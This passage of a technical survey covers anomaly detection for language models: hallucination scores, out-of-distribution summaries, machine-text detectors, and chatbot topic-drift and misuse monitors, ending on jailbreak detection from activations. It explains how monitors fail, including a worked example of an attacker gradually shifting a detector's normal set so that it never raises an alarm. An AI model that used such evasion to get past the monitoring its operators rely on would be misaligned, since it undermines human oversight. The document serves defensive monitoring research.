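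Xiao and Fan ran a fairer comparison with one-class detectors. They gave two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, 100 normal texts and no category names, and asked them to score new texts for any noticeable deviation in topic, intent, style or meaning. The models averaged 0.559 and 0.546 over the twelve datasets, compared with 0.811 for an autoencoder on Mistral embeddings of the same texts. Llama 3 scored exactly 0.500 on three datasets, the result a model gets if it gives every text the same score.

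Film reviews were the exception again. On one of the two collections, Mistral scored 0.821 and Llama 3 scored 0.809, while the best embedding method scored 0.556. So the models could sometimes detect the anomalies without being given the word "positive". They may have inferred from the examples that sentiment was what mattered, or they may rate hostile text as more abnormal than friendly text regardless of the examples. Making negative reviews the normal class would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that always rates hostile text as more abnormal would then score below 0.5.

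Yang and colleagues also asked four reasoning models to choose a detector for each dataset instead of judging the texts themselves. In 14 of 20 cases, a model's choices scored better on average than the mean of all the trained detectors. But the prompt named the anomalous category and included an example of an anomaly, so the result doesn't show that the models can choose well for a user who doesn't yet know what to look for.

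## Unusual outputs, false answers and machine-written text

People wrote most of the texts in these benchmarks. When a language model writes the text, it is less clear what the normal set should be. It could be the model's training data, its other answers to the same question, or human writing. Suppose a small model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney instead of Canberra. The sentence resembles many in its training data and reads as if a person had written it. If the model also gives the same answer every time, comparing the answer with any of these sets would not reveal the error.

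### Summaries and translations outside the training data

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) studied models that summarise articles or translate between English and French. The summariser, trained on BBC news, sometimes failed badly on articles from other publishers. For some CNN articles, its summary was "All images are copyrighted".

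Perplexity did worse than guessing at detecting such failures, although it had carried a little information about false news claims. Here it measures how improbable a summary is under the model that wrote it. It did badly because it was lower for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than for summaries of BBC articles, probably because a stock sentence is easy to predict word by word, whether or not it fits the article.

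Ren, Luo and colleagues instead averaged the model's final-layer activations over the article's tokens to get an input embedding, and over the summary's tokens to get an output embedding. They scored each with relative Mahalanobis distance, using a background drawn from general web text. For outputs, the normal set was the reference summaries of BBC articles, and the background was the summaries the model produced for web pages. This background needs no human-written summaries, and it contains the kind of poor output the model produces on unfamiliar text.

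The table shows how well each score separated BBC articles from other sources, as AUROC.

| Source | Perplexity | Input distance | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

An ordinary classifier trained to separate the normal embeddings from the background did even better on CNN and Daily Mail, with 0.989 for outputs. But it gave other news and casual dialogue similar scores, while relative distance placed other news between normal text and casual dialogue. That ordering is useful if the summariser should still attempt a CNN article.

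In translation, relative distance failed on legal texts, with an AUROC of 0.389 for inputs and 0.355 for outputs. Nearly half of the distinct words in these texts also occurred in the training data, the highest share of any test set. The model also translated legal texts well, so there was little reason to flag them. The benchmark counted them as out-of-distribution because of their source, which is a poor indicator of output quality.

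### Withholding poor outputs

To keep quality high, an operator can use selective generation, which shows an output only if it is likely to be good. To test this, Ren, Luo and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate summaries of 100 articles from each of four sources on a scale of 1 to 5. They compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

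| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

With 100 articles, chance alone often produces correlations of about 0.07, so the output distance had no measurable link to the quality of the BBC summaries. It helped only when the sources were mixed, because summaries from distant sources tended to be worse. Perplexity, by contrast, was informative on BBC articles, but its correlation fell to 0.068 on casual dialogues.

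The combined score adds the two percentile ranks:

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\mathrm{sum}} = \mathrm{PR}_{\mathrm{perplexity}} + \mathrm{PR}_{\mathrm{distance}}$$

A summary with higher perplexity than 80% of the others and a greater distance than 60% gets a score of 140. The system withholds the outputs with the highest scores. This removed summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept almost all the BBC, CNN and Daily Mail summaries until about 30% of all outputs were withheld. A correlation of 0.415 is still modest. Ignoring ties, it means the better of two random summaries has the lower score about 71% of the time, compared with 65% for perplexity alone.

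### The argument that false answers are out-of-distribution

A chatbot can also give false answers on familiar topics, which researchers often call hallucinations. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, argue that detecting hallucinations resembles the well-studied problem of detecting images that are unfamiliar to a classifier. The classifier has to give such an image one of its known labels, like the program that can only label a cat as a fruit or a vegetable. A language model is also a classifier, since it chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, and it has to choose one even when it lacks the knowledge to choose correctly. Liu and colleagues write that both tasks amount to measuring the model's uncertainty.

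The analogy is useful but imperfect, because the fruit-and-vegetable program has no label for a cat, while a language model's vocabulary already contains the tokens for "Canberra". More importantly, the argument assumes that a model is uncertain when it is wrong. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of a common misconception may repeat it with great confidence. This false answer is then typical of the training data, while a correct answer on an obscure subject may be less typical. A detector that uses only the model can therefore find false answers only when the model shows some uncertainty about them.

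### Distance to competing tokens

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues look for such traces in the last vector $z$ that the model computes before choosing a token. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has a weight vector $w_v$ and sometimes a bias $b_v$, and its score is $w_v \cdot z + b_v$. Let $\hat{c}$ be the token with the highest score. Their two measures, NCI and fDBD, come from work on classifiers:

$$s_{\mathrm{NCI}} = \frac{w_{\hat{c}} \cdot (z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu \rVert} \qquad s_{\mathrm{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c} \frac{|(w_{\hat{c}}-w_c)\cdot z + b_{\hat{c}}-b_c|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}}-w_c \rVert \, \lVert z-\mu \rVert}$$

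Here $\mu$ is the mean of $z$ over the training data. NCI is high when $z$ points strongly towards the chosen token's weight vector. The fDBD score measures how far $z$ would have to move before a competing token $c$ became more likely than the chosen one, averaged over $k$ competitors. The method averages either score over all tokens of the answer and flags answers with low averages.

For example, take two tokens with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), no biases, and $\mu$ at the origin. If $z$ is (2, 1), the token scores are 2 and 1, and fDBD is about 0.32. If $z$ is (1.6, 1.5), the scores are nearly tied and fDBD is about 0.03.

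The mean $\mu$ is a problem, because developers often keep training data secret, and there is too much of it to process anyway. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with the point where the model is most undecided, meaning that the token scores vary least:

$$\hat{z}_\star = \arg\min_z \sum_{v} \left(w_v \cdot z + b_v - \bar{l}(z)\right)^2$$

where $\bar{l}(z)$ is the average token score at $z$. This point depends only on the output layer's weights and biases, and without biases it is simply the origin. They justify the choice by the geometry of well-trained classifiers, whose mean should lie near such a point. On CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, NCI with the origin had an AUROC of 0.661 with a small Llama 3.2 model, compared with 0.628 when they estimated the mean from the benchmark's own training questions. These questions are not the model's training data, so the comparison doesn't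 show that the origin is close to the true mean.

When the origin replaces the mean, the method no longer has a normal set. It measures how decisively the model chose its tokens, so it is closer to a confidence measure than to the anomaly detectors described so far.

The table gives AUROC on CSQA and two sets of mathematical questions, GSM8K and AQuA. "Best rival" is the best of ten other methods that need no training, some of which compare three answers to the same question.

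| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Best rival | NCI | fDBD, all competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.696 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CSQA | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.772 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AQuA | 0.717 | 0.742 | 0.782 | 0.771 |

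The improvement is fairly consistent, though AQuA has only 254 questions, so differences of two or three points there could be due to chance. Restricting fDBD to the strongest competitors raised its results by up to about one point, but choosing how many to include required labelled answers. Computing the scores adds less than 1 millisecond per token to a generation time of about 32 milliseconds, while methods that compare answers have to generate every answer they compare.

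None of these results is good enough for a dependable alarm. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.76 catches about 26% of wrong answers when it falsely flags 5% of right ones.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, NCI reached 0.682 and perplexity 0.638. The small Llama model's outputs therefore showed some uncertainty when it repeated misconceptions, but the same calculation gives a catch rate of only about 16% at 0.682. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues also report that their method's advantage can shrink on TriviaQA, where answers often have only a few tokens to average over.

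### Disagreement among answers to the same question

Many commercial models don't expose their internal vectors. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use only what a model outputs. They sample 20 answers to each question and measure how much these differ, using four existing scores. Lexical similarity compares the answers' wording. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning and then computes

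$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the probability of meaning $C_i$. If every answer means the same, the entropy is 0. If two meanings are equally likely, it is about 0.69. The other two scores are a variant of semantic entropy with a different grouping method and a spectral score, which treats the answers as a network with links weighted by similarity.

This method has a real normal set, consisting of questions that the model reliably answers correctly. For each score, the detector computes a conformal p-value, which is roughly the share of normal questions with a score at least as high as the new question's:

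$$q = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{normal questions with a score at least as high}\}}{1 + \text{number of normal questions}}$$

It then sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest and flags the question if any of them satisfies

$$q_{(j)} \le \frac{\alpha}{(1+\epsilon)\sum_{i=1}^{K} 1/i} \cdot \frac{j}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false positive rate that the operator accepts and $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin. With four scores, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the margin ignored, the limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the p-values are 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.45. The smallest is above 0.012, so it doesn't raise an alarm by itself. But the next is below 0.024, so the detector flags the question because two scores are both fairly unusual.

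With enough normal questions, this rule provably keeps the false positive rate below $\alpha$ with high probability. The guarantee doesn't quite cover the published results, because the default of 1,000 normal questions was too few. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli also adjusted the limits empirically to reach the desired rate. The table shows the share of hallucinations caught at a 10% false positive rate, as a range over four models. CoQA contains questions about a passage, and TriviaQA contains general knowledge questions.

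| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 40.0–72.8% | 29.6–57.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 50.5–56.7% | 75.9–86.6% |
| Variant of semantic entropy | 56.3–71.3% | 77.8–90.4% |
| Spectral score | 61.1–68.1% | 84.8–89.5% |
| All four combined | 57.2–71.0% | 81.7–90.9% |

Combining the scores protects users who might otherwise have chosen lexical similarity. The combination improves less on the spectral score, which had the better worst case on both datasets, but it still beat the spectral score in six of the eight tests.

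These results look far better than those of the geometric method, but the labels favour methods that measure agreement. A question counted as normal only if at least 18 of its 20 answers resembled the reference answer. Answers that resemble the same reference also resemble one another, so the answers to normal questions were almost guaranteed to agree. A question with ten right answers and ten varied wrong ones counted as a hallucination, although a user might well have received a right answer.

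The labels also relied on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, with a threshold of 0.3. "He was born in 1921" scores 0.8 against the reference "He was born in 1912", so it would count as correct. Repeating a question can expose a guess, but not a mistake the model has learned. If a model wrongly names Sydney in all 20 answers, its semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible value.

### What hidden states add to output signals

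Reading a model's hidden states requires access and extra work, so it matters whether they contain information that the outputs lack. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) tested this with supervised probes in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They used five kinds of information for a strong baseline: the answer, its length and format, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals from token probabilities and repeated answers. They trained a classifier on each kind and another to combine the results, then added a classifier trained on hidden states and measured how much AUROC improved.

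In the open-ended task, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were given descriptions of software weaknesses and attack techniques and had to recall their catalogue numbers. A response counted as wrong only if it contained a number that doesn't exist, so a real number for the wrong weakness counted as correct. The other task used multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Outputs only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
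|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states were much better at detecting wrong catalogue numbers than wrong multiple-choice answers, but they improved less on the outputs alone for catalogue numbers. A better method of reading Qwen's hidden states raised their AUROC when used alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the outputs alone rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

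The gains on catalogue numbers were small partly because the baseline left little room for improvement. For Qwen, the numbers in the response were enough to reach 0.983, probably because the same invented numbers could appear in both the training and test data. For Llama, adding hidden states closed a similar share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on both tasks, about 14% on catalogue numbers and about 17% on multiple choice.

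The gain from hidden states also depends on how good the baseline is. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers. Hidden states added 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when it also included the explanation.

These findings are a reason for caution about hidden-state scores that researchers have tested only on their own. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, combine two such scores without labels. One, dispersion, measures how far an answer's token vectors $h_l^t$ lie from their mean $c_l$ in each layer. The other, drift, measures how far the average vector $\bar{h}_l$ of the most-attended tokens moves from one layer to the next:

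$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_l^t - c_l\rVert \qquad \text{drift} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\lVert \bar{h}_{l+1}-\bar{h}_l\rVert$$

False answers tended to have lower values on both measures. D2HScore reached an AUROC of 0.985 on a reading comprehension test with a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, but the probability of the chosen tokens reached 0.925 without using hidden states. On a set of science theorems with a similar version of Qwen, D2HScore reached 0.764 while token probability was no better than guessing, so D2HScore may add more in that case.

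Ding and colleagues compared D2HScore with seven other scores one at a time, not with a combination of output signals. Dispersion might partly reflect an answer's length or variety, which anyone can measure from the text. The probes of Li, Ma and Wang used only one layer, so a score that uses all layers could still add information. Adding D2HScore to a baseline like theirs would test this.

### Machine text as the normal class

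It isn't obvious whether a detector of machine-written text should treat human or machine writing as normal. Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Human Texts Are Outliers*, chose machine writing. They argue that language models write in similar ways, while people's writing varies too much by author, genre and subject for any sample to cover it. A two-class classifier would therefore learn the peculiarities of the human texts in its training data.

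They support this with a theorem. Let $D$ be a measure of how much the human texts in the training data differ from human writing in general, and let $q_H$ be the share of human texts. There is a classifier whose loss is within $\Delta$ of the best possible on the training data, but more than $0.9\,q_H(D+1)\Delta$ above the best possible on real texts. With $q_H = 0.5$ and $D = 99$, an excess loss of $\Delta$ in training can become an excess of more than $45\Delta$ on real texts. But the theorem only shows that such a classifier exists, not that training tends to produce it.

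In one collection, the embeddings of two machine-written texts were 0.30 apart on average, compared with 0.47 for two human-written texts. But the encoder was trained contrastively, and that training may have pulled the machine texts together.

The main detector uses Deep SVDD to pull machine texts towards a centre and labels texts far from that centre as human. A second part of its training objective uses human texts as negative examples, so it isn't strictly a one-class detector. The table compares it with DeTeCtive, a supervised detector, on a collection with texts from 27 language models.

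| Test | DeTeCtive | Deep SVDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Unseen subject areas | 0.765 | 0.979 |
| Unseen language models | 0.843 | 0.934 |

The gain on unseen subject areas is large and fits the argument about human variety. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from treating machine text as normal, because Zeng and colleagues compared their objectives with an ordinary classification layer but not with a version trained on machine text alone. Some figures for other methods are also inconsistent. For example, the detector Binoculars has an AUROC of 0.617 in their table but 0.881 in their discussion of the same test.

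*Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion* (2026) applies the same idea to embeddings of writing style, again with human texts as negative examples. The earlier method in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (2024) needs only a few documents from each language model of concern as its normal set.

The choice of normal class determines how a detector classifies texts that resemble neither typical human writing nor known machine text. If machine text is normal, the detector tends to classify an unfamiliar model's output as human, and a student could try to evade it by adding odd spellings. It may also flag formulaic human writing as machine-written. If human text is normal, the detector is more likely to flag the unfamiliar model's output, but also more likely to flag an essay by someone with an unusual style.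 A teacher who wants to avoid false accusations and a website that wants to block machine text may therefore prefer different normal classes.

*Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) takes human authorship as the default hypothesis and machine authorship as the alternative. A false positive is therefore a human-written text that the detector labels as machine-written, the error a teacher would most want to limit.

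A small number of labelled examples may make the choice unnecessary. *Non-Parametric Machine Text Detection via Multi-View Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a detector that uses 32 documents of each kind in its main experiments. The human documents must come from the setting where the detector will work, such as essays from the same course, but any available model can write the machine documents. This fits the claim that human writing varies more, and the detector handles that variation by using relevant human examples. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple supervised probes on a model's activations come close to their best performance with fewer than 100 examples, and improve AUROC on out-of-distribution text by 11 points. If so, earlier classifiers may have generalised poorly more because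 of the features they learned than because they used two classes.

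## Conversations outside the expected range

A company that deploys a chatbot usually expects a certain range of conversations. For a bank's assistant, the normal set might be a year of questions about balances, cards and transfers. A conversation outside this range is out of distribution for the assistant. At least four kinds of conversation can fall outside the range, and each needs a different response.

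| Case | Example at a bank | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | A customer wants help with chemistry homework | Explain what the assistant covers |
| Drift over several turns | A chat about card fees gradually turns to another customer's address | Look at where the conversation is heading |
| New kind of user | A customer asks for their balance in Haitian Creole | Answer the question |
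| Misuse | A customer politely asks how to split deposits so that the bank won't report them | Refuse, and perhaps alert staff |

A single anomaly score can't distinguish these cases. The homework question and the Creole question may both score high, although the assistant should answer the second. The question about deposits may score low because it uses ordinary banking vocabulary.

### Requests that no intent covers

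Older dialogue systems sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as "transfer money", and each intent triggers an action. A request that matches no intent is called out-of-scope. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset, now known as CLINC150, for testing how well systems detect such requests. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that are out-of-scope.

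The out-of-scope requests resemble the supported ones in style and often in topic. For example, the system can send a text message to the user's mother but can't create a contact for her. Such requests were also hard to collect, because about 31% of those that crowd workers wrote in response to out-of-scope prompts were actually in scope.

A classifier based on BERT chose the right intent for about 96% of supported requests. When Larson and colleagues let it reject requests when its confidence was low, it detected only 52% of the out-of-scope ones. They set the confidence threshold using 3,000 supported requests and 100 out-of-scope ones, which favoured accepting requests. Training on 250 labelled out-of-scope examples helped, but the best system still detected only 66%.

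In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) got much better results without training on out-of-scope examples. They trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to recognise the 150 intents, then scored each request by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest intent's mean.

| Method on CLINC150 | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
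|---|---|---|
| Word counts, classifier confidence | 0.915 | 56.1% |
| RoBERTa, classifier confidence | 0.971 | 87.5% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 92.7% |

The training on intents explains much of this success. It gathered the requests for each intent into a tight cluster, and the cluster means pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. Supported requests therefore varied mainly along about 150 directions, and out-of-scope requests could be detected in the remaining ones. RoBERTa's embeddings did not show this pattern before the training. The method therefore needs thousands of requests labelled by intent, though it needs no out-of-scope examples.

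The detector still made mistakes on requests closely related to those the system supported. The system could send text messages but not read them aloud, and the detector accepted a request to read a friend's message. Some other errors came from the labels. One request for today's weather forecast was labeled out-of-scope even though the system had a weather intent.

### Fewer examples and more intents

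A company launching a new chatbot may have only a few examples of each intent. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested detection with this little data on ROSTD, a dataset with 12 intents. AUROC was about 0.85 with five examples per intent and 0.998 with the full training set.

To find the cause, they kept the network they had trained on 60 examples but estimated the covariance matrix from about 30,000 requests. AUROC rose to 0.989, so the embeddings were good enough and the poor covariance estimate had caused most of the loss. A real user wouldn't have 30,000 requests, but shrinkage alone raised AUROC to 0.944 with the original 60. On CLINC150, shrinkage raised AUROC only from 0.943 to 0.948, because five examples of each of 150 intents already give 750 requests for estimating the covariance.

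Talur and colleagues also found that detection gets harder as a system supports more intents. When they increased the number of intents from a few to all 150, the average distance between out-of-scope and supported requests fell by 37%. This is a problem for general-purpose assistants, whose normal requests include far more than 150 kinds.

Language models have since made training on the intents optional. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a prompt that lists the intents, defines an out-of-scope label and includes the preceding messages. According to *DROID* (2025), such prompting is often too slow or needs too much memory for real-time use, and smaller models adapted to the task remain competitive. Work on embeddings also continues, and *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM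 Embedding* (2026) still uses CLINC150 as one of its three test collections.

### Pan's experiment with hidden states

A chatbot built on a large language model often has a subject to stick to rather than a list of intents. Pan tested whether the model's hidden states can be used to detect off-topic prompts. The experiment used two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, and two subjects, machine learning and AI safety.

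Pan fitted a separate one-class SVM to each layer's hidden states on the 20 on-topic examples, then chose the threshold that best classified 10 on-topic and 10 off-topic ones. The final test used another 10 of each.

The paper reports that several layers did very well, but it shows the results only in charts. It also announces a detailed error analysis but doesn't include one. It is inconsistent about whether the detector uses the hidden states of all tokens or only of the last one.

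The off-topic examples were easy to detect. One on-topic test prompt is about the components of an LSTM cell, a part of some neural networks, while an off-topic one is a request for a margarita recipe. The vocabulary differs so much that word counts might separate many of these prompts. *Trust The Typical* reports that nearly all detectors, including simple ones that use text embeddings, do extremely well when the normal texts are about mathematics and the anomalies are about subjects such as cooking or literature. Pan could have run a harder test with the same material by treating machine learning as the normal subject and AI safety as the anomaly.

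Pan credits the results to the hidden states but doesn't compare them with an ordinary text embedding. An embedding model would need less compute and might do just as well. Another useful comparison would have been a small supervised classifier trained on the 20 labelled examples used for the threshold.

The test set is also too small to establish a high accuracy. Even if a detector classified all 20 test examples correctly, its true accuracy could be as low as about 83%, since a detector with that accuracy gets a perfect score about 2.5% of the time:

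$$0.83^{20} \approx 0.024$$

Only the 10 on-topic examples count toward the false positive rate. If the detector flagged none of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 31% by the same standard.

Testing many layers makes a perfect score even less impressive. If the detectors for Llama 3.2 3B's 28 layers each had a true accuracy of 83% and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one got a perfect score would be about 50%. The errors surely overlap, so the real chance is lower, but the best layer's result is still likely to be higher than its true accuracy. Pan could have avoided this by using the tuning examples to choose a layer and reporting only that layer's test result.

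The examples Pan prints are single prompts and statements, not conversations. The experiment therefore suggests that a detector can use hidden states to distinguish very different topics, but it doesn't show that such a detector can catch a gradual change of subject or misuse within the expected topic.

### Drift over several turns

To detect drift, a monitor has to compare messages with one another or with some other reference. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) defines two such comparisons using embeddings:

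$$D_{\mathrm{p2p}}(t) = 1 - \cos(e_{t-1}, e_t) \qquad D_{\mathrm{c2p}}(t) = 1 - \cos(c_{t-1}, e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of the user's prompt at turn $t$, and $c_{t-1}$ is the embedding of the whole conversation up to the previous prompt. The first measure compares consecutive prompts, and the second compares a prompt with everything before it. A third measure adds up the distance travelled since the start.

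The first measure can miss slow drift. Suppose that each prompt's embedding points 10 degrees away from the previous one, always in the same direction. Each step has a distance of only 0.015, but after nine steps the embedding is at right angles to the first one, a distance of 1. The steps add up to about 0.14, a total that a user could also reach by switching back and forth between two related questions.

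*HoloAegis* (2026) instead keeps two running averages of a conversation's embeddings, one that follows recent turns closely and one that changes slowly. It raises an alert when the directions of the two averages differ enough. This should catch a lasting change of subject, but if the subject changes slowly enough, the two averages will stay too close together to trigger an alert.

These measures compare a conversation with its own past. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025), in *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations*, found that this comparison works poorly in short conversations. They used 400 annotated LinkedIn-style conversations generated by GPT-4-Turbo. In most of them, someone offers an opportunity such as a research collaboration and later asks for personal information. The researchers treated the first such request as the moment of drift.

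Their detector is a one-class SVM on message embeddings. They compared two sets of normal messages. One contained messages from other conversations, written before any request for personal information. The other contained the conversation's own recent messages. The table also includes a rule that always declares a drift at the fourth message. A drift counts as located if the alarm comes at the request or within the next two messages.

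| Method | Drifts located | False alarms in conversations without drift |
|---|---|---|
| Normal set from other conversations | 78% | 35% |
| Conversation's own recent messages | 87% | 99% |
| Always the fourth message | 87% | 99% |

When the normal set was the conversation's own recent messages, the detector did no better than the fixed rule. Fraudulent requests typically came in the sender's second message, so the detector had almost no earlier messages to use. The normal set from other conversations worked much better, but its false alarm rate of 35% is still far too high for most uses.

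This result also depended on labels, which Şenol and colleagues used to pick out the normal messages and choose the detector's settings. With only 40 labeled conversations for this, the detector scored slightly worse than one that never raises an alarm. The score was the average of the share of drifts located and the share of drift-free conversations that raised no alarm.

Drift was also common in legitimate conversations. Of the 316 conversations with a request for personal information, 104 were harmless, for instance because the sender needed an email address to send documents. The detector finds changes but can't separate fraudulent ones from legitimate ones. The researchers used language models for that step, and the models recognised between 62% and 99% of fraudulent drifts but at most 50% of legitimate ones.

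The assistant's behaviour can drift too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this drift along a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant role from other roles. The models drifted most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and stayed stable in conversations about coding. An operator who flags such drift would therefore probably flag many people seeking emotional support. The drift may be a good reason to check the model's answers, but it isn't evidence that the users are doing anything wrong.

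In the experiments of *Drift No More?* (2025), drift levelled off after some turns instead of growing throughout the conversation, and reminding the model of its goal reduced it. If that holds for a deployed assistant, an operator could set the alert threshold above the level where drift usually settles, instead of treating every departure from the conversation's opening as suspicious.

### New users and a changing normal set

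A detector can also flag an ordinary question because it is written in a minority language or a dialect, with words that don't appear in the normal set. Podolskiy and colleagues saw a mild version of this on ROSTD, where vocabulary differences between the training and test requests caused some errors.

An overall false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Suppose that 2% of the harmless messages a bank receives are in Haitian Creole, and the detector flags 60% of them. If it flags 3.9% of the other harmless messages, the overall rate is still only about 5%. An operator who had chosen a 5% rate would see the expected figure, even though the detector was flagging most of the harmless messages in Creole.

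Testing a detector in many languages doesn't always measure how well it works in each one. In *Trust The Typical*, a detector trained on safe English prompts reached an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. But the safe prompts in these tests came from the paper's own collection, which it describes as English. The Turkish figure therefore seems to measure how well the detector separates toxic Turkish from safe English, so a detector that flagged all Turkish text would do very well on that test.

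The detector responds to more than language, since its AUROC for toxic English prompts was 0.980. But checking whether it treats Turkish speakers fairly would require testing it on harmless Turkish prompts. An operator can do this without examples of misuse by collecting ordinary messages from each group of users and measuring what share the detector flags. If the rate is much higher for one group, the operator can add more of that group's messages to the normal set or give the group its own threshold.

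Adding new messages to the normal set has its own risk, because some of them may be misuse. Suppose a nearest-neighbour detector flags any message more than 1.0 away from its third-nearest normal message, and every month the operator adds all unflagged messages to the normal set. A user could send three nearly identical messages 0.9 beyond the edge of the normal set. The detector would pass them, and after the update they would form the new edge. The user could repeat this for ten months and move the edge by 9 units without triggering an alarm.

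The same updating rule can also cause the detector to keep flagging legitimate new uses. If it flags the first questions about a new type of account, those questions never enter the normal set, so it keeps flagging similar ones. Automatic updates can therefore lead a detector to pass more messages from patient attackers while it still flags ordinary customers. To limit both problems, a person can review a sample of flagged messages before each update, along with messages that the old detector would flag and the new one would pass.

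### What deployed monitors use

Many available tools for monitoring chatbots are supervised. *Trust The Typical* describes current safety systems as relying on specialised classifiers that learn to detect known categories of harm. It compares its one-class detector with several of these classifiers, including Llama Guard and WildGuard, and with commercial moderation services such as OpenAI's. An operator can place any of these tools in front of a chatbot, but their availability doesn't show what each developer uses on its own traffic.

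Computing time is probably not what limits one-class detectors. The same paper describes running its detector inside vLLM, a program for serving language models, and checking the output every 20 tokens. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

A more important advantage of supervised classifiers may be that they can identify the type of harm. If a classifier labels a message as fraud, an operator knows roughly what to do. A high anomaly score could equally come from homework, a message in Creole or an attack, so someone still has to read the conversation.

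Supervised filters also provided most of the useful detection in the study by Şenol and colleagues. Their full system first flagged conversations with a supervised filter based on word frequencies, then ran the one-class drift detector on those conversations and asked a language model to judge any drift. Removing the drift detector barely changed the final results, because it found drift in 214 of the 219 flagged conversations.

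On 1,000 new conversations, the filter caught 96% of the malicious ones with a precision of 84%. Ten language models that judged the same conversations directly had precisions between 64% and 75%. GPT-4-Turbo had generated both the training and the test conversations, so the filter may have benefited from learning that model's typical wording.

The filter missed 18 malicious conversations in this test. Each of the five language models tested on them detected between 44% and 83%. A second monitor may therefore be more useful on conversations that the first one has cleared than on those it has flagged. A one-class detector would also have the best chance of finding a kind of misuse that nobody had labelled among the cleared conversations, but this system did not pass them to its drift detector.

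## Jailbreaks and harmful requests as outliers in activations

A supervised filter learns from labelled examples of known attacks, but attackers keep inventing new ones. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar et al., 2025) cites one study that sorted jailbreaks into 10 patterns and a later one that found 21 categories. A detector fitted only to safe text can avoid this problem only if new attacks differ noticeably from that text and harmless requests remain similar to it.

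### Early outlier scores for prompts

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried to detect harmful requests from a language model's activations. They computed an outlier score for each request, using ordinary requests for help as the normal set, and rejected requests that scored too high. The score was a simplified form of relative Mahalanobis distance, and it needed few or no harmful examples.

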